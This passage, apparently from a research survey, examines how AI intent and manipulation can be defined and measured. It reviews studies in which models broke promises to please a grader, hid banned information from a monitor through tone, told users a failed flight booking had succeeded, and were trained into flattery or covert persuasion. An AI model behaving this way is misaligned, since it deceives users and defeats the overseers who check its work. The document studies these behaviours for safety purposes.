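The new definition keeps some of the old one's difficulties. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10 and a job worth another 10. Good grades lead to the job, so if they were guaranteed she would not study, and the grades form a minimal set by themselves. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. By the definition, then, she intended the grades but not the job, although she wanted both. Adding a variable for her sense of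 accomplishment fixes the problem, so the answer depends on how finely a researcher divides the situation into variables.

The same thing happens in a version of the trolley problem where the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley will stop only if it hits a man standing on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a variable only for his death, that person counts as intending the death. This is the problem of closeness again, and the editor in version 2 could exploit it by asking for a model with a separate variable for checking the paper.

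Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternatives considered. Someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if it was another job at the same pay. If the alternatives include an action exactly as good as the one he chose, no outcome has to be guaranteed to make up the difference, so the minimality condition leaves him with no intended outcomes. A company could pick the alternatives that suit it, just as it could pick the baseline for an impact incentive.

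### Fixing the outcome and watching what changes

Researchers can seldom directly observe what a system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test that does not require knowing either. The researcher holds the outcome fixed and checks whether the system behaves differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

Suppose a researcher finds users who are already as polarised as outrage posts would make them, and who will stay that way whatever they see. If the direct chance of a click on an outrage post is 0.4, outrage posts get 0.7 expected clicks from these users and calm posts get 0.8. A system that maximises clicks switches to calm posts, so it had been showing outrage posts in order to polarise people. If the direct chance is 0.6, outrage posts get 0.9 expected clicks and calm posts still get 0.8. The system keeps showing outrage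 posts, so polarisation was not a sufficient reason by itself.

The behavioural test matches the original definition only under two assumptions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises its expected utility after every change a researcher makes. It must also abandon its old policy whenever the alternative is at least as good, because a system that kept the old policy out of indifference would seem to have had no aim. Real systems may break the first assumption badly. A recommender trained for years on people it could polarise might keep showing them outrage posts even when this no longer maximised its expected utility, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had not intended to polarise them.

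Ward and colleagues first applied the test to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When other researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, and getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them, so the coin was an intended outcome for that agent. A full test would have checked every minimal set containing the coin, which was not feasible.

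Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended a regular-strength aspirin, provided he was not allergic. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It kept hinting when the user suggested an apple but stopped once the user said "banana".

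A third demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. When the user made the same request but added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped translating once he said he already knew how. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4 had not connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Ward and colleagues also consider the possibility that GPT-4 knew what it was translating and the extra sentence shifted its priorities from being helpful to being harmless. In that case, GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user.

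A control could help separate the explanations. If GPT-4 also refused when the user said he did *not* know how to make C-4, the refusal would not depend on the guarantee. The heart-attack result needs a similar check, because a sentence about an ambulance both fixes an outcome and changes what counts as good advice. In both cases the researchers only told the model that the outcome was settled, so the result depends on how the model interpreted this.

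### Changing what a model believes

Later researchers have tried to make such comparisons more reliable. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a way to judge an agent after an incident using two scores. The first measures agency, roughly how much the agent could have affected the outcome. The second, an "intention quotient", measures how closely the agent's behaviour fitted the aim of bringing that outcome about. If the scores are inconclusive, the method generates variations on the incident and averages over them, so "not enough evidence" is a possible verdict.

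Language models raise a further problem because they write one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. To work out what a model would have written given a different prompt, some researchers rerun it with that prompt and the same random choices. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that this method always makes the token the model originally wrote more likely, even where it no longer suits the new situation. The rerun may therefore hide a change in what the model was trying to do.

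In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They test whether a model is trying to do what its users or developers want, or to score well with the grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so to separate them the researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, while users prefer double ones. In the other copy's documents, this is reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader scores higher, the model is following the grader.

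The grader's preferences need to conflict with someone else's. In early trials with documents about only one party, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please its users would also have adopted the grader's style. Training the model to hold the belief, rather than stating it in the prompt, makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict in a prompt, some models sided with the users because they guessed that this was what the evaluators wanted to see.

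The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because its training had not fully worked.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when those preferences were reversed. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.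 A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty in these tasks depended on what it thought the grader wanted. But it comes from a single training run, and the extra training could have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, so a finding of no effect on a new model would be hard to interpret. The method also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, since both would behave the same way.

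### Whether manipulation requires intent

If intention is so hard to establish, it may be a mistake to include it in the definition of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort possible definitions by whether they involve incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focus on manipulation that the designers did not intend, and say that the system itself has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

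They find that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to learn the behaviour its reward favours, and an untrained system could, by a very unlikely fluke, behave as manipulatively as possible. Harm is hard to define without judging which changes in people's beliefs are bad. Covertness seems more likely to be essential, because someone who knows about an attempt to influence her has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not.

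There is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. But a definition that leaves intent out would count a covert, harmful message as manipulation even if the system sent it while still trying out actions at random and its reward happened to favour it. Carroll and colleagues think that is too broad, because the system did it by accident and does not do it consistently. The recipient might reply that the message still worked on her. Carroll and colleagues' argument is more persuasive as advice about what to look for, since a system that keeps finding new ways to influence someone will be harder to stop than one that did so once.

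At the other extreme, some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that software which orders maths exercises to help students learn would be useless if it didn't influence what those students believe. A student can also ask for that influence.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues against requiring intent for manipulation. One influential account defines manipulation as an attempt to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This definition covers a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but it wrongly excludes manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour when nobody meant to trick anyone. The paper suggests that this unintended kind may turn out to be the greater threat.

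More recent definitions tend to refer to a goal or objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define it as an AI system covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. The objective may come from an operator's instructions or from incentives in training, so a researcher need not show that the system planned anything. The maths software also falls outside this definition, provided that students know what it is for.

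Under this definition, the difficulty becomes identifying the system's objective. Smith and colleagues ran an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers knew the chatbot's hidden objective because they had written it, but an outsider studying a commercial chatbot would have to infer one, with tests like those above. The definition also leaves out influence that serves no objective. If a recommender's most enticing posts happen to polarise people, and polarising them does not serve its objective, the definition does not count the change in their politics as steering.

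### Side effects that are almost certain

Under criminal law, Bob had direct intent to collect the insurance, because that was his purpose. He had only indirect, or oblique, intent to destroy Alice's car, because he knew that it would almost certainly burn. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts both ideas to software. His main example is a man who puts a bomb on an insured plane to collect the payout. The man does not need the passengers to die, but English courts can find him guilty of murder if their deaths were virtually certain and he foresaw this.

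Suppose a man plants a bomb to destroy a passenger plane, but the bomb has only a one in ten chance of going off. He might claim that he didn't expect the passengers to die. Ashton rules out this defence by asking what would almost certainly happen if the plan succeeded. If the bomb destroys the plane, the passengers will die, so the man obliquely intends their deaths. There is an exception for someone who is trying to prevent the harm he causes, such as a father who throws his child from a burning building to save her life.

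An agent can directly intend a result that is unlikely to happen. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Ashton's definition of direct intent also treats a foreseeable result as aimed at if the agent had another option that was less likely to cause it. Bob could have left the garage alone, which would have been safer for the car, so on a literal reading he directly intended to destroy the car. Ashton includes this clause because courts have to infer aims from choices, but it nearly removes the distinction he wants to draw between aiming at a result and foreseeing it. Ward and colleagues keep the distinction, and their definition covers only direct intent.

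On the strict reading, Dennis Wrong's "intended and foreseen" is closer to direct intent, since both exclude Alice's car and the fear in version 3 of the editor's case. If "foreseen" means expected, Wrong's phrase is slightly narrower than direct intent, because it also excludes the assassin's lucky shot. On the loose reading, where foresight is enough, the phrase is closer to indirect intent, but the two still differ. An editor who thought her front page would probably frighten people, but was not nearly certain, foresaw the fear without indirectly intending it.

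Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, so he finds indirect intent an attractive standard for judging them. Indirect intent is also easier to establish, because a court can often find it without identifying the system's exact aim. His follow-up paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds it to two existing formal definitions of intent without needing to know the system's utility function.

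However, indirect intent requires the system to have predicted the harm, and many systems predict very little. Ashton notes that some learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, without predicting their other effects. A recommender of this kind may have no estimate of its users' opinions. If its most enticing posts also polarise people, it has neither direct nor indirect intent to polarise them, even if this happens every time.

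## What removing the incentive protects and what it leaves exposed

Suppose the designers of a recommender do not want it to change its users' politics. They could remove anything the system would gain by doing so, which is what rewarding it for predicted clicks was meant to do. Or they could limit how much it changes people, whether or not it gains from the change. The first approach would restrain the newspaper editor in version 2, who sold papers through fear, but not the editor in version 3, who frightened the same readers while trying to interest them in street names. The second would restrain both, but it might also restrain an editor whose readers were learning something.

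### How a path-specific objective works

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the first approach into a general method. Designers first mark the parts of the world that they do not want the agent to use as a means. These "delicate" states are hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical even to write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid a trader's software to move it on purpose.

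The designers then estimate how the delicate state would have evolved if the agent had followed some default, and reward the agent as if the state had evolved that way. In the notation used earlier for instrumental control incentives, with Z as the delicate state, an ordinary agent picks the action a that maximises E[U(a, Z(a))]. An agent with a path-specific objective picks the a that maximises

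E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is the default and Z(ā) is the delicate state that would have followed from it. The agent's effect on Z no longer changes its score, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to choose the default. Designers can simulate what would happen to the delicate state under a policy they trust. If they cannot simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how the state usually changes. Or they can assume that the state stays as it is now. All three assume that designers can say what would have happened without the agent's influence. The default must also not depend on what the agent does, even indirectly, or the incentive will return.

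An agent trained this way does not try to keep the delicate state constant, and it can still respond to changes. If a user takes up gardening, the recommender can show her posts about gardening, but it gets no extra reward for having caused her to take it up.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a small game where an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is too slow, so it earns a reward of only 1. The short route would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. Pushing him into the water earns nothing in itself but clears the path, so an ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short route.

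The modified agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores each plan as if he stayed where he was. On that assumption the short way is always blocked, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1. The designers wanted this lower score because the original reward left out something they cared about. If they had deducted 11 for pushing anyone into the river, the ordinary agent's plan would have scored −1 and the modified agent's would still have scored 1. That deduction would have solved the problem in a game this simple, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what to deduct.

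The researchers then gave the agent a one in ten chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, then took the short way and collected the 10. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after deductions for pushing. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, since the person is already in the river and taking the long way would not help him.

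However, the agent has no reason to help him out of the water, or to avoid knocking him in by accident. Suppose the long way ran along an icy bank where anyone hurrying past would knock him in. The agent would still go that way, because its score is calculated as if he stays on the path, and he would suffer the same harm as if it had pushed him on purpose.

### When by-products are harmless

Whether this matters depends on how easily accidents happen. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also liken stability to safety in computing, as opposed to security. Making people type out a command before a program deletes a project makes accidental deletion unlikely, but it will not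 stop anyone who wants to delete the project. Path-specific objectives suit things that are protected against accidents but not against intent.

An agent with no incentive to influence a stable state is safe in that respect, even if it still influences the state. If the state is unstable, removing the incentive may achieve very little.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But they add that this stability could fail if the content that most interests a user, given her present views, would also radicalise her. The recommender described earlier had this problem, because its outrage posts were more enticing than its calm ones even before anyone's opinions changed.

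One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. A company could therefore show that its system had no incentive to change anyone's political views and still not know whether it was changing them.

### A recommender that changed people's tastes

The second experiment used a simulation of a recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for earlier research. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose which articles to show and receive a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks whose users have become more predictable, although nobody designed the networks to make users predictable.

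Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They changed the contest to give each network the score it would have had if preferences had followed the default, then ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. All three ways of choosing the default slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts. The networks predicted clicks about as well as before, users' loyalty changed at much the same rate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

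Preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changes people's preferences faster than a random one because it shows them the same topics more often. For example, an older remedy moves the networks between groups of users so that each network benefits less from the changes it causes. When the researchers tested this remedy, it slowed drift at first by slowing down learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted more.

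Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is not enough to ensure safety in an unstable environment. The clearest evidence is the random recommender, which caused drift even though it learned nothing and had no objective, and therefore no incentive. But the simulation cannot show how unstable real people's preferences are. Its users always became more interested in what they saw, whereas a real reader may tire of a topic.

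### Removing incentives from language models

Sahbane and Ward (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives as a remedy for deception in two simple games. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related method on a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for the later results of its actions, so it can learn to set up its own later success in ways nobody notices. Under their method, the reward for each step is only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, regardless of what happens later. They prove that the model then has an instrumental control incentive on the current state and rewards, but not on later ones.

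In their main test, the model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the test cases were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct test cases that were trivial to pass, such as a set in which every case had the same answer. It got high scores, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the new method, it got lower scores during training but wrote better code. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

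This is good evidence that removing an incentive can change what a language model learns. It is also a favourable case for the method, because the easy test cases were a means to a higher score later. If the model had written them for some other reason, such as because they were simpler to write, the new method would not have discouraged this.

The incentive can also return if the overseer's estimate depends on real outcomes. In another test, the model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. The researchers had invented data in which nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. When they based approval of a summary on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading it, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone without mentioning it, and the frozen copy used that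 information in its decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, the model still has an incentive to make a human rater think its action will turn out well. The method also cannot prevent sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, because a flattering answer can earn its reward in a single step.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such rewards. The study examined a preference model, which developers use in training to score replies by how much people are predicted to like them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply might disempower the user, for example by making a value judgement for her. The preference model sometimes scored disempowering replies higher than the alternatives, possibly because people like them in the short term. A system trained on such scores could learn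 to make people's decisions for them even if it gained nothing from their later dependence.

Instructions can also give a model an aim that its training did not. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as steering users towards a particular option or making them more dependent. The model used emotional tactics that weakened users' resistance. Instructions to be objective and respect users' autonomy tended to reduce the most serious manipulation. But the researchers warn of a tendency to manipulate without explicit prompting, and removing the goal from the instructions would not address this.

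### Limiting influence whatever its aim

The alternative to removing the incentive is to target the effect itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. During training, designers would penalise the recommender for any change they have no particular reason to trust. The researchers trust preferences that stay the same or that change as they would have if the user had seen random recommendations, which they call a natural shift.

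They measure change indirectly, by estimating how much a user would have valued the items she now picks if she still had her initial preferences, and if her preferences had shifted naturally. They add both values to her actual engagement, with equal weight, and train the system to maximise the total. If the system gives her new tastes and satisfies them with items her former self would have disliked, the low value under her initial preferences offsets the gain in engagement.

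The researchers tested this on simulated users who were most predictable, and so easiest to engage, when they had certain preferences. A long-term recommender maximised engagement over the whole interaction, while a short-sighted one maximised it only for the next step.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
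| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users strongly towards one set of preferences. They were highly engaged, but with items that would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalty largely corrected this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a company that earns its money from clicks might disagree.

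The short-sighted recommender did not account for later engagement, so it had no incentive to change users' later preferences. It still shifted them in the same direction, though less far. This supports the finding from the random recommender that a system can change people's preferences without an incentive to do so.

Real designers cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained recommenders on a user model learned from records of what simulated users saw and chose. In this test, the penalty reduced engagement from 6.40 to 5.48 and raised the value under initial preferences from −1.24 to 5.61. This is encouraging, but no real people took part, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation.

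They admit that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes, because no list of trusted changes is complete. They also do not want the system to actively keep people's preferences fixed, but penalizing change can give it a reason to, as Carey noted about impact measures.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes two kinds of impact measures that apply to the whole environment. Reachability measures require that certain states of the world remain possible, so an agent that smashed a vase would lose credit because nobody could restore it. Attainable utility measures require that goals other than the agent's own remain achievable. Both are hard to use outside simple settings such as grid worlds because they require observing the state of the environment, which is harder when that state includes a user's beliefs.

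Penalties for a specific harm are easier to apply. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do favours for one another, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. When the researchers penalised that harm, the share of trap favours that caused it fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier changes had caused seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. Such reports are possible because broken code fails its tests, but there is no comparable signal when a user becomes slightly more suspicious of her neighbours.

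### Setting a budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose a fixed limit, which they call "bounded influence", instead of a penalty. The limit applies whether a system changes someone's preferences intentionally or as a by-product. One of their examples is a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and ends up shortening people's attention spans.

The limit compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under a baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between them at time t, the system must satisfy two conditions:

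Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t.

B is meant to limit the total change, and δ to limit its speed. As written, neither quite does. Suppose a system moves someone half a point away from the baseline in the first week and then leaves her there. If B is 6, her budget runs out after twelve weeks, though she changed only once. And δ limits how far she can be from the baseline at any moment, so the system could still move her the whole permitted distance in a day.

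The conditions can also miss polarisation, because they compare expected preferences. If the system is equally likely to push a user from the middle of a left-right scale to either end, her expected position is still in the middle, so Δ is zero. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point and leave open how to represent preferences, so a later version could correct these faults. They have not yet tested the constraint in experiments.

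Gaps like these are more dangerous if a system still gains from influencing people, because training may then favour whatever kinds of influence the measure misses. Designers therefore have a reason to combine the two approaches. A path-specific objective could remove the incentive to exploit these gaps, and the budget would cover at least some of the side effects that the objective ignores.

### Influence that people want

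A limit on all influence also restricts influence that people have asked for. Someone may use a therapy chatbot because she wants to change how she thinks. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of minimal intervention does not suit every case, and suggest that a human tutor might serve as the baseline for educational software. The software could then influence a student about as much as a tutor would, but someone would first have to decide which tutor sets the standard.

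In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why such decisions cannot be left to a formula alone. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 now but at 100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time, it will convert him if it has at least three rounds. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired man to exercise. He does not want the nudge now but would want it once he felt more energetic. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so any rule based only on that structure must treat them alike, although many people would forbid the first kind of influence and welcome the second.

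The same paper compares eight objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences can change. One scores actions by the preferences people would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues place both path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty in this category, and their example of Derek shows how this approach can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he will not pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. The assistant encourages him because the preferences he would have had without it favor becoming a poet. He then finds that he hates the life. The assistant gains nothing from this change in his preferences, but its encouragement has still made him miserable.

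The 2022 penalty is in the same group, so it is not a strict limit on influence. A strict limit would require Derek's preferences to evolve exactly as they would have without the assistant. That limit would protect him from the life he would hate, but in most of the paper's examples the only way to satisfy it is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that a system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences that person could come to have. This rules out converting Bob, because he objects to it now, but also the personal trainer's nudge, because the tired man objects to that. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that designers cannot avoid judging which influence is acceptable.

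Doing nothing is not always cautious, either. Suppose a man is already addicted to gambling when he starts using an AI assistant. A limit on influence, measured from where his preferences were already heading, would count helping him quit as a large influence and leaving him to gamble as none. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate in cases like addiction, where a system may have to change what someone wants to preserve his agency.

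## Evidence on aimed and unaimed influence by deployed AI systems

By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report lists "influence and manipulation" among the risks from malicious use, and risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks. It therefore covers AI's effects on people's minds in two separate chapters, depending on whether anyone intended them. Individual studies are harder to sort this way. In some, training rewarded influence that no developer wanted. In others, researchers who were worried about accidental slants had to create the slant on purpose.

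### Training on users' approval

Users rate chatbots for free, so companies have good reason to train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This also rewards a model for pleasing whoever is rating it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model would go to please its raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model long since replaced by newer ones. They repeatedly retrained it on ratings of its replies from other language models playing its users.

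Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Simulated users who were tempted by drugs gave high ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. When its flight-booking tool failed without the user being able to see it, the model learned to say that it had booked the flight, or to question whether the user should go to New York in that weather.

At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for the conversations about drugs, so a further experiment used a population in which only 2 per cent did. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it was given about them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before.

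Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Even when ordinary safety training made up as much as three quarters of the data, the model kept encouraging drug users, although it did better on the standard tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking people out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

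These experiments differ in what the reward depended on. In the conversations about drugs, the user rated the reply at once, so nothing he did afterwards could affect the reward. The model had an incentive to please him but none to make him relapse, so any relapse would have been a side effect. In another setting, users were considering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The user's choice could therefore affect the reward, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, so their evidence for an incentive to win approval is stronger than their evidence for an incentive to change how people live.

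The model's aim is also hard to determine. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering the same user twice, once with a gullible character and once with an independent one. The reasoning changed with the user's character, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for him, sometimes by misreading what he had said. This would be evidence of an intention to manipulate if written reasoning reliably showed how a model reaches its answers, but Williams and colleagues point out that it may not. A behavioural test of intention would instead check whether the model stopped encouraging a user once it believed that he would approve of any reply.

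A similar effect reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

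OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its explanation how much the new reward contributed. Nothing in it suggests that anyone at the company wanted the flattery. On Wrong's strict definition, OpenAI influenced its users without exercising power over them. Lukes would say that it did exercise power, because its testers had noticed something and the company could have looked into it. OpenAI resembled the editor who left her readers' letters unopened, except that it had some warning. For Morriss's practical purposes, developers now have the power to make a chatbot flatter people, whether or not they want it, because anyone who has read the explanation knows one way to do it.

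Flattery can also have effects that bring a model no reward. *Who's in Charge?* reports a 2025 finding by Cheng and colleagues that people who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic model became less willing to reconcile. A model may get better ratings for agreeing with its users, but not for prolonging their quarrels. That harm is a side effect, like the fear caused by the editor who only wanted to print street names.

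### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company that wanted to change people's opinions could write that aim into the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, without training a model to do it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a subtle attempt of this kind.

The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters, mostly Californians, to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned people to groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. The others had the same chatbot without these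 instructions. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 of them to a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, but a finer scale based on three questions showed a small shift. The table gives the results on that scale, along with those of an earlier test in which paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it.

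| What people experienced | Shift in the intended direction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Hidden argument, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Hidden argument, estimate for those who actually received it | 0.068 |
| Hidden argument, people with an opening for it in the last 24 hours | 0.099 |
| Conversation about social media with a favourable slant | 0.168 |
| One open argument | 0.36 |

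Part of the explanation is that many people never saw the argument. The researchers chose basic income because it is close to everyday talk about jobs and money, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw it mentioned. Yet even among those who did see the argument, views shifted only about a fifth as much as in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to raise the topic shifted no more than the rest. The hidden mentions were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

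The timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it. Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so they do not know how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

Both chatbots aimed to move each user away from his own opinion, so that aim can't explain why one effect was ten times the other. Hiding the aim seems to have made it harder to achieve, because a chatbot that raised basic income more often or argued for longer would have risked revealing it. In Brian Barry's terms, trying improved the chance of winning a person over by about 0.01 when the aim was hidden and 0.21 when it was open.

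The researchers' aim did affect what they did next. After five weeks only a third of the users had come across the argument, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested topics about money on the home page. Within three weeks the share had risen to 60 per cent. The editor who wants the mayor out does the same when he tries something else after fear stops working. If the chatbot had had the same slant by accident, nobody would have had a reason to expose more users to it. A hidden aim is thus a poor guide to an effect's current size, but it is a reason to expect someone to try to increase it.

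Users exposed to the secret instructions were also 0.113 standard deviations less willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend, about three times the shift in their views on basic income. If a company tried this, the main effect might be one it did not want.

The experiment cannot rule out success by a more determined company. Velez and colleagues gave the model deliberately mild instructions and did not train it, though training can make a model more persuasive. But they also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

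The researchers wrote the aim down, so it is not in doubt. Dennis Wrong would have to call the covert argument an exercise of power to the extent that it worked, though Russell would think it a small one. Lukes counts only significant effects, and a one-point effect among a few thousand people may not qualify. A chatbot with millions of users could still decide a close election with an effect of that size, as the newspaper editor did with two thousand votes.

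### Slants in writing assistants

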